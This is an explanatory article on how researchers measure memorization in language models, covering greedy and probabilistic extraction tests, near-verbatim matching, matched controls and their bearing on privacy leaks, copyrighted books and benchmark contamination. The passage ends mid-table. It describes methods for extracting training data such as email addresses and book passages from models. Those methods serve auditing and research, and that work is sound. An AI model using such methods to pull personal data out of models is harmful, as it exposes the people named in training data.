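# Which measures of memorization in language models track privacy, copyright and benchmark contamination

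## What memorization is and why people measure it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer builds it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a very large collection of text, called the training set. Most of the information in the weights is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a news story. Some is specific to particular documents, and occasionally it is detailed enough for the model to output a page of a book word for word. Memorization is the information about particular training text that a model's weights hold beyond what general knowledge of language would supply.

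People measure memorization because of three concerns. Training sets taken from the web contain personal information, which a model may reveal, and copyrighted books and articles, which it may reproduce. They also contain the questions and answers of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, so a high score may reflect recall rather than ability. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveyed 120 papers and found no universally accepted definition of memorization. Different measures often produce different results for the same model.

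A hypothetical training set makes the differences easier to follow. It contains thousands of copies of a software licence across code repositories, dozens of copies of a copyrighted novel, the only web page that gives a particular resident's home address, and a benchmark question posted with its answer on a study forum.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens come to roughly 37 English words, by the estimate of Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives its generation probability, the chance that the model outputs exactly that passage after a given prompt:

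P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The program then chooses tokens according to a rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so outputs vary between attempts. Loss measures how well the model predicts an existing text. It is the average, over the text's tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training the model means reducing its loss on the training set.

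These quantities can lead to different conclusions about the same text. Suppose a model gives every correct token in passage A, which is fifty tokens long, a probability of 0.9. In passage B, also fifty tokens long, it gives 49 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, but at one point it gives the correct token 0.4 and another token 0.5. Greedy decoding reproduces A perfectly but fails on B because it picks the wrong token at that point. Sampling produces A about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005) and B about once in four (0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.24). B also has the lower loss, 0.03 against 0.11. A researcher who relies on greedy decoding would still call A memorized and B not. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) criticizes the field's usual greedy test because it doesn't account for the randomness in a model's output.

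Web collections contain many exact and near-exact copies of the same text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that most criteria for memorization correlate strongly with the number of copies. Copies are hard to count because a sentence may occur once in one exact wording and a million times with a comma moved. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore treat a near-duplicate of a training text as training data too.

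### What the weights hold and what the model outputs

Memorization means that a model's weights store a text, while extraction means that the model reproduces the memorized text in response to a prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, call memorization a back-end phenomenon and extraction a front-end one. Nobody can simply read stored text off the weights, so researchers mostly infer memorization from outputs, and they can miss memorized text or count text that wasn't memorized.

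A model can output training text that it has not memorized. In Cooper's example, a prompt begins "Repeat after me" and supplies the first line of a Harry Potter book. The chatbot can copy the line from the prompt even if its weights store nothing of the book. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a less obvious example, in which a training example contains a request for 2 to the power of 100 and the answer. A model that outputs the right digits may have stored them or done the arithmetic.

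A model can also memorize text without that text being extracted. Suppose that training on the page with the home address raises the probability that the model produces the address after the resident's name from one in a trillion to one in ten million. The weights now hold a trace of the page, but sampling would almost never produce the address.

Parties to copyright lawsuits have fought over this distinction. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its evidence included near-verbatim copies of its articles generated by GPT-4. OpenAI replied that the prompts used to produce them were misuse. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's case by saying that one can find its lead article on a toothpick, given sufficiently exact instructions for measuring the toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a neutral tool, encodes features of its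 training data. Cowen's joke does show why we should check how much of the text the prompt had to supply. The toothpick instructions must contain the whole article in coded form, whereas the newspaper's prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs and the outputs continued for hundreds of words.

Morris and colleagues argue that generating a text does not prove memorization, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string. Cooper and colleagues reply that generation is good evidence of memorization when the model assigns the text a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training set reaches. Both positions require an estimate of how well the model would predict the text if it had not trained on it. Morris and colleagues get this estimate from a second model that stands in for general knowledge of language, while Cooper and colleagues get it from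 the comparable text.

Three measures recur throughout this literature. One is discoverable memorization, which a researcher who has the training data tests by prompting the model with the opening of a training passage (the prefix) and checking whether it continues with the true remainder (the suffix). *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, describes this as the most widely used measure in industry and academia.

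In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) distinguish extractable memorization from discoverable memorization. Extractable memorization covers only the training text that someone without the training data can get the model to output. Cooper and colleagues have since added the conditions that the model's probability of generating the text exceeds a calibrated threshold and that extraction succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

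Counterfactual memorization measures how much better, on average, models predict a text if they were trained on it than if they were not. Zhang and colleagues devised it to distinguish memorization of rare text from memorization of common text.

### What a measure should estimate

Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, complained that lawyers on both sides were citing privacy research for something it did not measure. Carlini and co-authors had looked for personal data, prompted models adversarially to find the worst case, and reported lower bounds. Their first large study extracted 600 training examples from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and some readers mistook 600 for the total number it had memorized. The team had checked only 1,800 candidates by hand, and a third of them were memorized. Finding 600 was enough to show that leaks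 happen, which is what a privacy researcher wanted to show, but the figure is close to useless for estimating how much of any one book a model can reproduce.

For personal information, a good measure would estimate what someone can learn about a person because that person's data was in the training set. It would exclude a model's guess at a writer's home town from a few innocuous posts, which invades the writer's privacy even though the model has memorized nothing about them. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) divides privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds. Even a perfect measure of memorization would cover only one of them, the leakage of training data, and would miss others such as agents that pass on the contents of private documents and searches that assemble scattered public facts.

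Exact wording hardly matters when a model leaks private information. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training sentence that states John Smith's phone number and a model that outputs the same number in a new sentence about calling him. A test that looks for the original sentence would miss this leak. The mere presence of someone's data in the training set can also be sensitive, for instance when the set consists of a clinic's records. Membership inference targets this directly by trying to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. However, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that limiting what an adversary can infer about the training set does not by itself stop the model from emitting a memorized string.

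For protected works, memorization measures should cover how much of a work people can reproduce with the model, how faithfully, and with how much effort. The amount alone can badly mislead. Cooper makes this criticism of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported coverage of up to 85–90% for some books. That figure pooled matches as short as five words from 100 outputs per excerpt, or about 30,000 outputs for a typical book, and putting the fragments in order would require the book itself. Cooper accepts the paper's separate finding of unbroken passages hundreds of words long as genuine extraction. Neither finding establishes whether the output could replace buying the book, which Cooper treats as a separate question. Whether the weights themselves count as a copy is another legal question, and the output is only evidence for it.

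For benchmarks, the quantity is how many points of a score come from exposure to the test. *ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to the real task, rather than as the presence of test questions in the training set. Using two terms is clearer. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close variants of it, in the training data, and the score effect is the resulting change in score. If a model scores 78% and would have scored 74% without the exposure, the score effect is four points. The effect can be zero under heavy contamination if the model would have answered the leaked questions correctly anyway. It can also be negative. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that, on one benchmark, exposure to questions in one format lowered accuracy on the same questions in another.

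| Concern | Unit | Summary that matters | Weights or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | One person | Worst case | Anything an observer can reach: outputs, token probabilities, or the weights if the developer publishes them |
| Protected works | One work | Share of that work, with its fidelity and the effort required | Outputs, with the copy in the weights as a separate legal question |
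| Contamination | One benchmark | Average effect, in points | Scored answers, even if the model never outputs the test text |

No single percentage works for all three rows. Suppose a researcher draws passages at random from the invented training set and reports the share that the model continues correctly. The licence, with its thousands of copies, raises the figure, and the novel raises it a little. The resident cares only about whether the model outputs the address, but the page containing it is one passage among billions, so the figure stays the same either way. The figure also doesn't show whether the forum post changed the model's answer to the benchmark question.

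Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of otherwise ordinary models, each between zero and 256 times, and scored each kind of text differently. They recorded the loss on the book passages. For the biographies, they simulated an attacker who knows some of a person's details and prompts the model for the rest. They measured accuracy on most of the test questions by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability.

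### Four tests for a measure

A measure may suit one concern and fail another, so each needs checking against each concern separately. Four questions do most of the work.

1. Does the measure rise when the harm rises? On one set of inserted passages, Wei and colleagues could detect a difference in loss at four copies, while a test of verbatim reproduction showed nothing until sixteen. For the novel, the less sensitive test may be the better one, since a slightly lower loss gives nobody a chapter to read. For a clinic's records, where presence alone is sensitive, it misses the harm.

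2. Does it stay low when there is no harm? A model that recites the software licence injures no one, because the licence exists for people to copy. A measure that discounts common text will rightly ignore it. The same measure may then go wrong on the novel, whose dozens of copies are what make it easy to reproduce.

3. Can anyone compute it on real models? Prompting with training passages requires the training data, and developers of commercial models keep theirs secret. Exact generation probabilities require access to the model's token probabilities. Counterfactual memorization requires many models, trained on different subsets of the data, which is out of the question at the size of a commercial system.

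4. Does it keep its meaning as models grow? Larger training sets dilute any one document, so "forty copies" describes a different degree of exposure in a small collection than in a vast one. Better models also complete more text correctly without having stored it. A weak model that outputs all 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 has probably memorized them, whereas a model that can do the multiplication may have had no such line in its training set at all.

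## Discoverable memorization: prompting with the start of a training passage

The usual test for discoverable memorization has four steps.

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training set.
2. Prompt the model with the first 50 tokens, the prefix.
3. Have the model generate 50 more tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare these with the true last 50 tokens, the suffix. The passage counts as memorized only if every token matches.

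The researcher repeats this for many passages and reports the share that match, known as the memorization rate. In the hypothetical training set from the previous section, most passages of the software licence would probably match. The page with the home address would match only if the model reproduced the address and all the text around it without a wrong token.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) chose a definition of this kind because it was practical. Counterfactual memorization would have required them to train hundreds or thousands of models. Another measure, exposure, takes thousands of generations per text and works only for secrets that researchers planted in the training data. The greedy test takes only one generation per passage, but running it on an entire 800-gigabyte training set would still have taken one graphics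 processor more than 30 years, so they tested samples. They called the text that passed "extractable", a word that later authors reserve for text an outsider can obtain.

Google and Meta adopted the test in their technical reports on new models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports much lower rates on a large sample of training passages than for earlier Gemma and Gemini models. An automatic detector found no personal information in the outputs that matched the training text. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a test on over 700,000 training documents, again with lower rates than before. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that no memorization was detected in about a million samples. Its developers trained the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the result.

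However, publishing the figure is voluntary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training data to reduce the risk of recitation but gives no memorization rate, so readers cannot tell whether the decline continued.

### Model size, duplication and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues used the test to study what makes memorization more common. They tested the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text dataset. These models are small and old by today's standards.

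A random sample of the Pile contains too few heavily repeated passages to show the effect of repetition, so the researchers built a second sample balanced by number of copies. For each passage length from 50 to 500 tokens, they took 1,000 passages from each of a series of narrow ranges of copy counts, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861. The sample contained roughly 500,000 passages in total. They prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the output matched those tokens exactly.

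The memorization rate rose log-linearly with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length, so multiplying any of these by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to the rate. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points on the balanced sample. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies but often reproduced those with hundreds. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A fixed 50-token prompt therefore misses text that the model has stored but reproduces only after a longer prompt.

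Larger models are also better at guessing, which could have produced the same pattern without any extra memorization. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the balanced sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Some successes in any such test come from predictable text like this, a problem discussed in the next section.

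These relations held less consistently in other models. With T5, a family of models that fill in missing words, larger models again memorized more, but the number of copies did not reliably predict memorization. The models reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the lower range were mostly blank space. Removing duplicates from the training data cut the memorization rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had originally had fewer than 35 copies. It did not help for those with more than about a hundred, perhaps because the procedure had missed near-copies. The developers of the OPT models had also removed duplicates, and had used a somewhat different mix of text. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, even though the OPT model was about 500 times larger.

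Larger models still memorize more in some newer families, but the size of the effect varies. Google DeepMind found only a marginal difference between the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, though the 1-billion-parameter model memorized less. In OLMo 2, a family whose training data are public, the memorization rate continues to rise between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The section on storage capacity discusses what the relation with size means.

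### Counting attempts instead of one greedy answer

The greedy test gives a yes or no for each passage, and the answer can be misleading in both directions. The previous section described a passage A that greedy decoding reproduces and a passage B that it does not, even though sampling produces B nearly fifty times as often. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues report real cases like B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. In one, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix, but second at the next. Greedy decoding chose the other token, and the output drifted away from the training text. With the correct token at that position, the model would have finished the passage correctly. Under ordinary sampling, it produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

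Their alternative, probabilistic extraction, computes the probability, q, of generating the suffix from the prefix. The researcher already has the true text, so there is no need to generate anything. They run the complete passage through the model once to get a probability for every possible next token at each position, then multiply together the probabilities of the tokens that make up the suffix. If the sampling rule allows only the 40 most probable tokens, as in most of this work, they first set the probabilities of all the others to zero and rescale the rest. This takes no more compute than the greedy test. One pass also covers every possible split of the passage into prefix and suffix, since changing the split only changes which probabilities go into the product.

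From q it is a short step to the number of attempts someone would need. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the text at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To make that chance at least p, the number of attempts must satisfy

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The table shows what different values of q mean in practice, including those of passages A and B.

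| Generation probability q | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (passage B) | 3 | 11 |
| 0.515% (passage A, 90% per token) | about 135 | about 580 |
| 0.1% | about 690 | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 690,000 | about 3 million |

Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which is part of the Pile. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test gave a rate of 1.3%, while the probabilistic rate rose to 9.04% as they allowed more attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. With no practical limit on attempts, the higher figures include every email whose suffix the model could produce under the sampling rule, however rarely, so they are better read as upper limits than as estimates of how much a user might see.

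When users make few attempts, the greedy test overstates what they see. For the smaller of those two models, it took about 17 attempts per email for the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing to approach the greedy rate. When the required chance was 99.9%, it took about 169. Passage A illustrates this, because it passes the greedy test every time but a user who samples will rarely see it.

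The choice of method can change which of two models appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another model trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts tested. A developer who used the greedy rate to pick the safer model would have picked GPT-Neo, which is the worse choice for users who sample.

Later studies often count a passage as extracted if q is at least 0.1%. Over 50 tokens, this requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. A token that is not the model's top choice has a probability of at most 50%, so ten such tokens would bring q below 0.1%. The correct token must therefore be the model's top choice in at least 41 of the 50 positions. Whether this rules out good guessing depends on the text.

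### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching also counts some passages as not memorized because of trivial differences. Carlini and colleagues examined passages that appear thousands of times in the Pile but that the 6-billion-parameter model had apparently not memorized. Many of the model's completions were mostly correct and differed only in unimportant characters.

The usual remedy is to allow some edits. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the common method of counting the edits needed to turn the output into the true text, dividing by the length and accepting anything below a chosen threshold. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind accepted an edit distance of up to 10%, or five edits in 50 tokens if the distance is measured in tokens, and reported a roughly 24-fold increase on average from exact to approximate memorization. *Gemini 2.5* gives the corresponding increases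 as 1.5-fold for the original Gemma and 14-fold for Gemini 1.5. An exact-match test would therefore miss a growing share of the near-copies that Google's models produce.

A tolerance treats all edits alike, which matters for personal information because one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, though a similar error would hardly matter for a copyright claim. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the training text is an encyclopedia entry on a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Olympics, and the greedy output is the same except that the year is 1984. The edit distance is 10% of the tokens, so the output would count as a near-copy under a 10% tolerance, although the model got the one specific fact in the passage wrong.

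Combining tolerance with probabilities is harder, because it requires the total probability of every continuation within the permitted number of edits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token suffix by at most two substitutions, too many to check one by one. Sampling is not much better, since a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 outputs.

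Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate this risk with less computation. At each position, their program extends every partial continuation with the model's 40 most probable next tokens and keeps only the 20 most probable results. At the last position it keeps all the extensions, up to 800 complete continuations, each with its exact probability. It then adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the training text. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-copy, because the search may have dropped other near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples.

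The gain can be large for a single passage. With one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters produces the exact suffix 14% of the time and something within five edits of it at least 72% of the time. For the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages of the novel fell below the 0.1% threshold for exact text but passed it with five edits allowed. Under the sampling rule, the model could not produce most of these passages exactly. The differences were often as small as a space after a dash, and some may come from other editions of the book in the training data. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages, so exact matching misses more as models grow, at least for this book.

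### Models that fill in blanks in any order

Prefixes and suffixes make sense for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start from a text in which some or all tokens are blank and fill in the blanks over several steps, in an order that can vary between runs.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the probabilistic test to diffusion models. The researcher blanks out any set of tokens in a training passage, shows the model the rest and estimates how likely it is to fill in every blank correctly within n attempts. Blanking out the second half gives the usual test of prompting with the start of a passage. Because q now depends on the order in which the model fills the blanks, the researchers average over many runs instead of using a single pass.

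The number of steps turns out to matter. If a model fills all the blanks in one step, it chooses each token without knowing what it has put in the others. With more steps, each token it has already restored helps with those that remain. Luo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed order of filling, dividing the work into finer steps never lowers the chance of exact recovery, provided that additional correct context never makes the model worse at the remaining blanks. Their experiments broadly agree. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that they had trained further on the Enron emails, could restore 9 of 3,000 email addresses when it filled all the blanks at once and 179 when it filled them one at a time. (An address counted if it had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts.)

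They also trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters. The left-to-right model could reproduce 213 of the 3,000 addresses and the diffusion model at most 16. This is evidence that diffusion models leak less, but the test had both models continue the text that came before each address, which is what a left-to-right model is trained to do. The gap might be narrower if the test blanked out other parts of the text.

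### How the settings change the rate

A memorization rate is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to measure it. The table compares rates for the same model and text source when one or two settings differ.

| Setting | Model and text | Rate with one choice | Rate with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix length | GPT-Neo family, 6 billion parameters, balanced sample of the Pile | 33% with 50 tokens | 65% with 450 tokens |
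| Suffix length | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 7.54% with 10 tokens | 0.74% with 50 tokens |
| Decoding | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% with greedy decoding | 1.42% with q of at least 0.1% |
| Tolerance | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia, greedy decoding | 0.61% for exact matches | 1.62% with up to five edits |
| Decoding and tolerance | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% for greedy, exact matches | 2.57% for q of at least 0.1%, up to five edits |

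Suffix length has the largest effect here. The figures come from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, in which Cooper and colleagues used the same prefixes for both suffix lengths. A good model will often guess ten tokens, which are only a few words, so the higher rate includes guesses as well as memorized text. Researchers have not agreed on a standard length. Pythia's developers used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the suffix. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that many researchers accept a 32-token suffix as evidence but that 50 is more common.

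A longer prefix raises the rate for a different reason, by giving the model more context to retrieve text it has already stored. Long prefixes therefore help developers find as much memorized text as possible before release. The results are less relevant to ordinary use, because few users will happen to type 450 tokens of a training document.

The measured rate of memorization can double depending on what counts as a match. The standard test counts an output only if it continues the prefix as the passage being tested does. But the same prefix may occur in several documents with different continuations, and the model may reproduce one of the others. When Carlini and colleagues counted any output that appeared anywhere in the training set, the rate for passages with 100 copies rose from 15.8% to 32.6%. They kept the narrower rule for their other experiments because searching the whole training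 set for every output took too much computation.

When every setting is the same, comparisons between one developer's models are reasonably informative, and Google makes them in its reports. Comparisons between developers are less informative because each developer draws passages from its own training set. A set with more boilerplate will give a higher rate even if the models reproduce every other kind of text equally often.

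### What an average over random passages leaves out

Duplicated text raises the measured memorization rate in a random sample because text with more copies is more likely to be drawn and more likely to have been memorized. Carlini and colleagues' rates varied widely with the choice of passages. The 65% rate for their largest model came from a sample balanced by number of copies and length. In a random sample from the Pile, the same model completed only 7% of passages, even with a much longer prompt of 950 tokens.

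To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hypothetical training set contains a billion passages. The software licence is 20 passages long and has 5,000 copies, so it accounts for 100,000 of them. If the model reproduces all of it, the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. The novel is 1,500 passages long and has 40 copies, so it accounts for 60,000 passages. If the model reproduces a third of it, which would be a serious matter for the publisher, the rate rises by 0.002 points, a fifth of the increase from the harmless licence. The page with the home address is a single passage, and if the model reproduces it, the rate rises by a ten-millionth of a point.

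For the same reason, a random sample with no leaks can still leave many undetected. The largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, enough for 140 billion passages of 100 tokens. Suppose an auditor tests a million random passages from a collection of that size, and the model reproduces personal information in none of them. By the usual statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than three passages in a million would leak, or fewer than 420,000 in the whole collection. The result would be good evidence that such leaks are rare, but no evidence about any particular person, whose passage had about a one in 140,000 chance of being in the sample.

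A researcher can do better by choosing passages that fit the concern. Carlini and colleagues reported rates separately for each band of duplication, which at least separates the licence from text that occurs once. Researchers who study books test overlapping passages throughout a single work, as a later section describes. For personal information, Luo and colleagues used only passages that contained an email address or a phone number and scored the model on that item alone. Their figure of 213 addresses out of 3,000 therefore measures a specific kind of leak. But they prompted the model with the 100 tokens that came before each address in the training data, which someone outside the company would seldom have.

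## Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model may output a training passage only because it is easy to predict or because the prompt contains it. To measure how often a model can follow a "repeat after me" prompt without having memorized the text, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model, to repeat word for word the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data. It succeeded with 70.1% of them, and with 70.6% of 3,000 entries dating from after its training data ended. The similar rates show that the model was copying from the prompt, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorization.

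"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) avoided this problem by using only short prompts. Short prompts rule out asking the model to repeat a long text, but not subtler ways of supplying the text in the prompt. One later method searches for any prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a slightly looser rule for success, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from a 14-token prompt. They also got a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from a 22-token prompt that contained several of his words. Brunson made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained, so the model could not have memorized it.

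### Comparing training text with text the model has never seen

Cooper and colleagues address this problem with a matched comparison. The researcher gathers the passages to be tested, called candidates, and similar passages that the model never saw in training, called controls. The controls should come from the same kind of source as the candidates and have the same format and length. They must also have no close copies in the training data. The researcher then runs the same procedure on both sets, with the same way of choosing prompts, sampling rule and score, which is usually the generation probability. If the controls score as high as the candidates, the candidates' scores are not evidence of memorization.

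To decide how high a score has to be, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks a new observation among known ones. With N controls, a candidate's p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The researcher sets an acceptable false-positive rate in advance and claims that the model memorized the candidate only if p is at or below that rate.

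Suppose a researcher has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. The model generates the three highest-scoring controls with probabilities of 4%, 0.3% and 0.08%.

| Candidate's generation probability | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Claim of memorization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No |

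The same rule can be written as a threshold. The candidate must score strictly higher than the Kth-highest control, where K is the accepted rate multiplied by N + 1 and rounded down to a whole number. Here K is 2, so the threshold is the second-highest control's score, 0.3%. With 19 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, so a stricter test needs more controls. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 in their main experiment, which allows rates as low as 0.02%.

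If the model never saw the candidate, and the researcher chose it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to rank in any of the 20 positions. It therefore has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of ranking in the top two. This holds however the scores are distributed, and ties can only make the test stricter.

The guarantee limits how often the test flags text that the model has never seen, not the chance that a particular claim of memorization is wrong. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the model has memorized ten of them and has never seen the rest. The test will flag about ten unseen passages by chance, so about half of the publisher's claims will be false. The false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls that the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate lies between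 about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

The model may still have memorized a candidate that fails the test. It might reproduce the passage after a longer prefix or under a different sampling rule. It might also have memorized the passage only weakly. The home address in the opening section, for example, had a probability of one in ten million, so it fails if the model gives some control a probability of one in a million. A test that avoids false claims but misses some memorized text suits a party that has to prove copying in court. It suits a privacy audit less well, because there a missed leak is usually worse than a false claim.

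This test handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule, because the controls score as high as the candidates. That raises the threshold, so almost no candidates pass.

Finding good controls is the hard part. Text from after the training cutoff is the obvious choice, but new documents often quote old ones. A control that contains old text may score very high, which raises the threshold and hides real memorization. It is more serious if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, because the threshold is then too low and the test wrongly flags more text as memorized than its stated error rate allows. Sometimes no close match exists. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote no Sherlock Holmes stories after the training cutoff, so a researcher who tests the existing ones has to use controls such as other detective fiction, and should disclose this when reporting the result.

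### Wikipedia passages and the 50-token minimum

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023 as candidates, and 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. Every prompt was 50 tokens long, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
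|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the later passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduces controls at about a quarter of the rate for training passages, though the comparison does not show which matches were guesses. With 50-token suffixes, the rate for controls falls almost to zero. The model reproduced only one, which turned out to contain older text.

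Greedy decoding finds ten times as many matches with short suffixes as with long ones. The last two rows use generation probabilities instead, and there long suffixes reveal more than twice as much memorization as short ones at the same false-positive rate. Many passages that the model has never seen contain ten predictable tokens in a row, such as the full name of a well-known institution, so a 10-token suffix is evidence of memorization only if the model gives it a probability close to 1. Few passages run for 50 tokens without an unpredictable word, and each such word lowers the probability of an unseen passage much more than that of a memorized one.

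This is the main reason for the usual minimum of 50 tokens, though 50 is not a sharp boundary. When Cooper and colleagues tried every suffix length from 1 to 50, the amount of memorization they could detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose with length. At a rate of 10%, it stopped rising at about 25 tokens. Fifty tokens is a reasonable default for ordinary prose when a researcher has no controls.

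The 50-token minimum makes less sense for phone numbers, passwords and other short strings that are hard to guess. The right controls for a phone number are other phone numbers, and a model will hardly ever guess ten random digits correctly. A ten-digit match can therefore be stronger evidence of memorization than a 30-word match from a press release. A privacy audit that applied the minimum to every string would discard the short matches it is meant to find.

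The experiment also helps judge the common 0.1% threshold for generation probability. Only two of the 5,000 controls reached it, and both contained text from before the cutoff. For Wikipedia prose and this model, the threshold therefore seems to exclude guessing and is stricter than necessary.

Even a few bad controls can greatly lower the measured rate of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, and most of those 12 were among the highest-scoring. They kept these in their main results to show that such errors make the test more cautious. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing them raised measured memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% of passages. The 2.64% in the table is therefore probably too low as well.

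Matched controls also help show whether larger models memorize more or only guess better. Using the cleaned set of controls and sampling from the full vocabulary, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each OLMo 2 model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, and after subtracting that rate, they found memorization in 7.6% of passages for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 13-billion model and 11.4% for the 32-billion model. Better guessing therefore does not explain the whole increase with size, at least in this family, although at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the two larger models both had a memorization rate of 3.7%.

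### Testing a whole book

A publisher wants to know about one book rather than a population of passages. Cooper and colleagues compared a book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with one that the same author published after the training cutoff. Moving through each book in small steps, they prompted the model with 50 tokens and computed the probability of the next 50. They set the threshold for memorization in the older book at the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

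They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has memorized. Leaving those lines in would have made the threshold far too high.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
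|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
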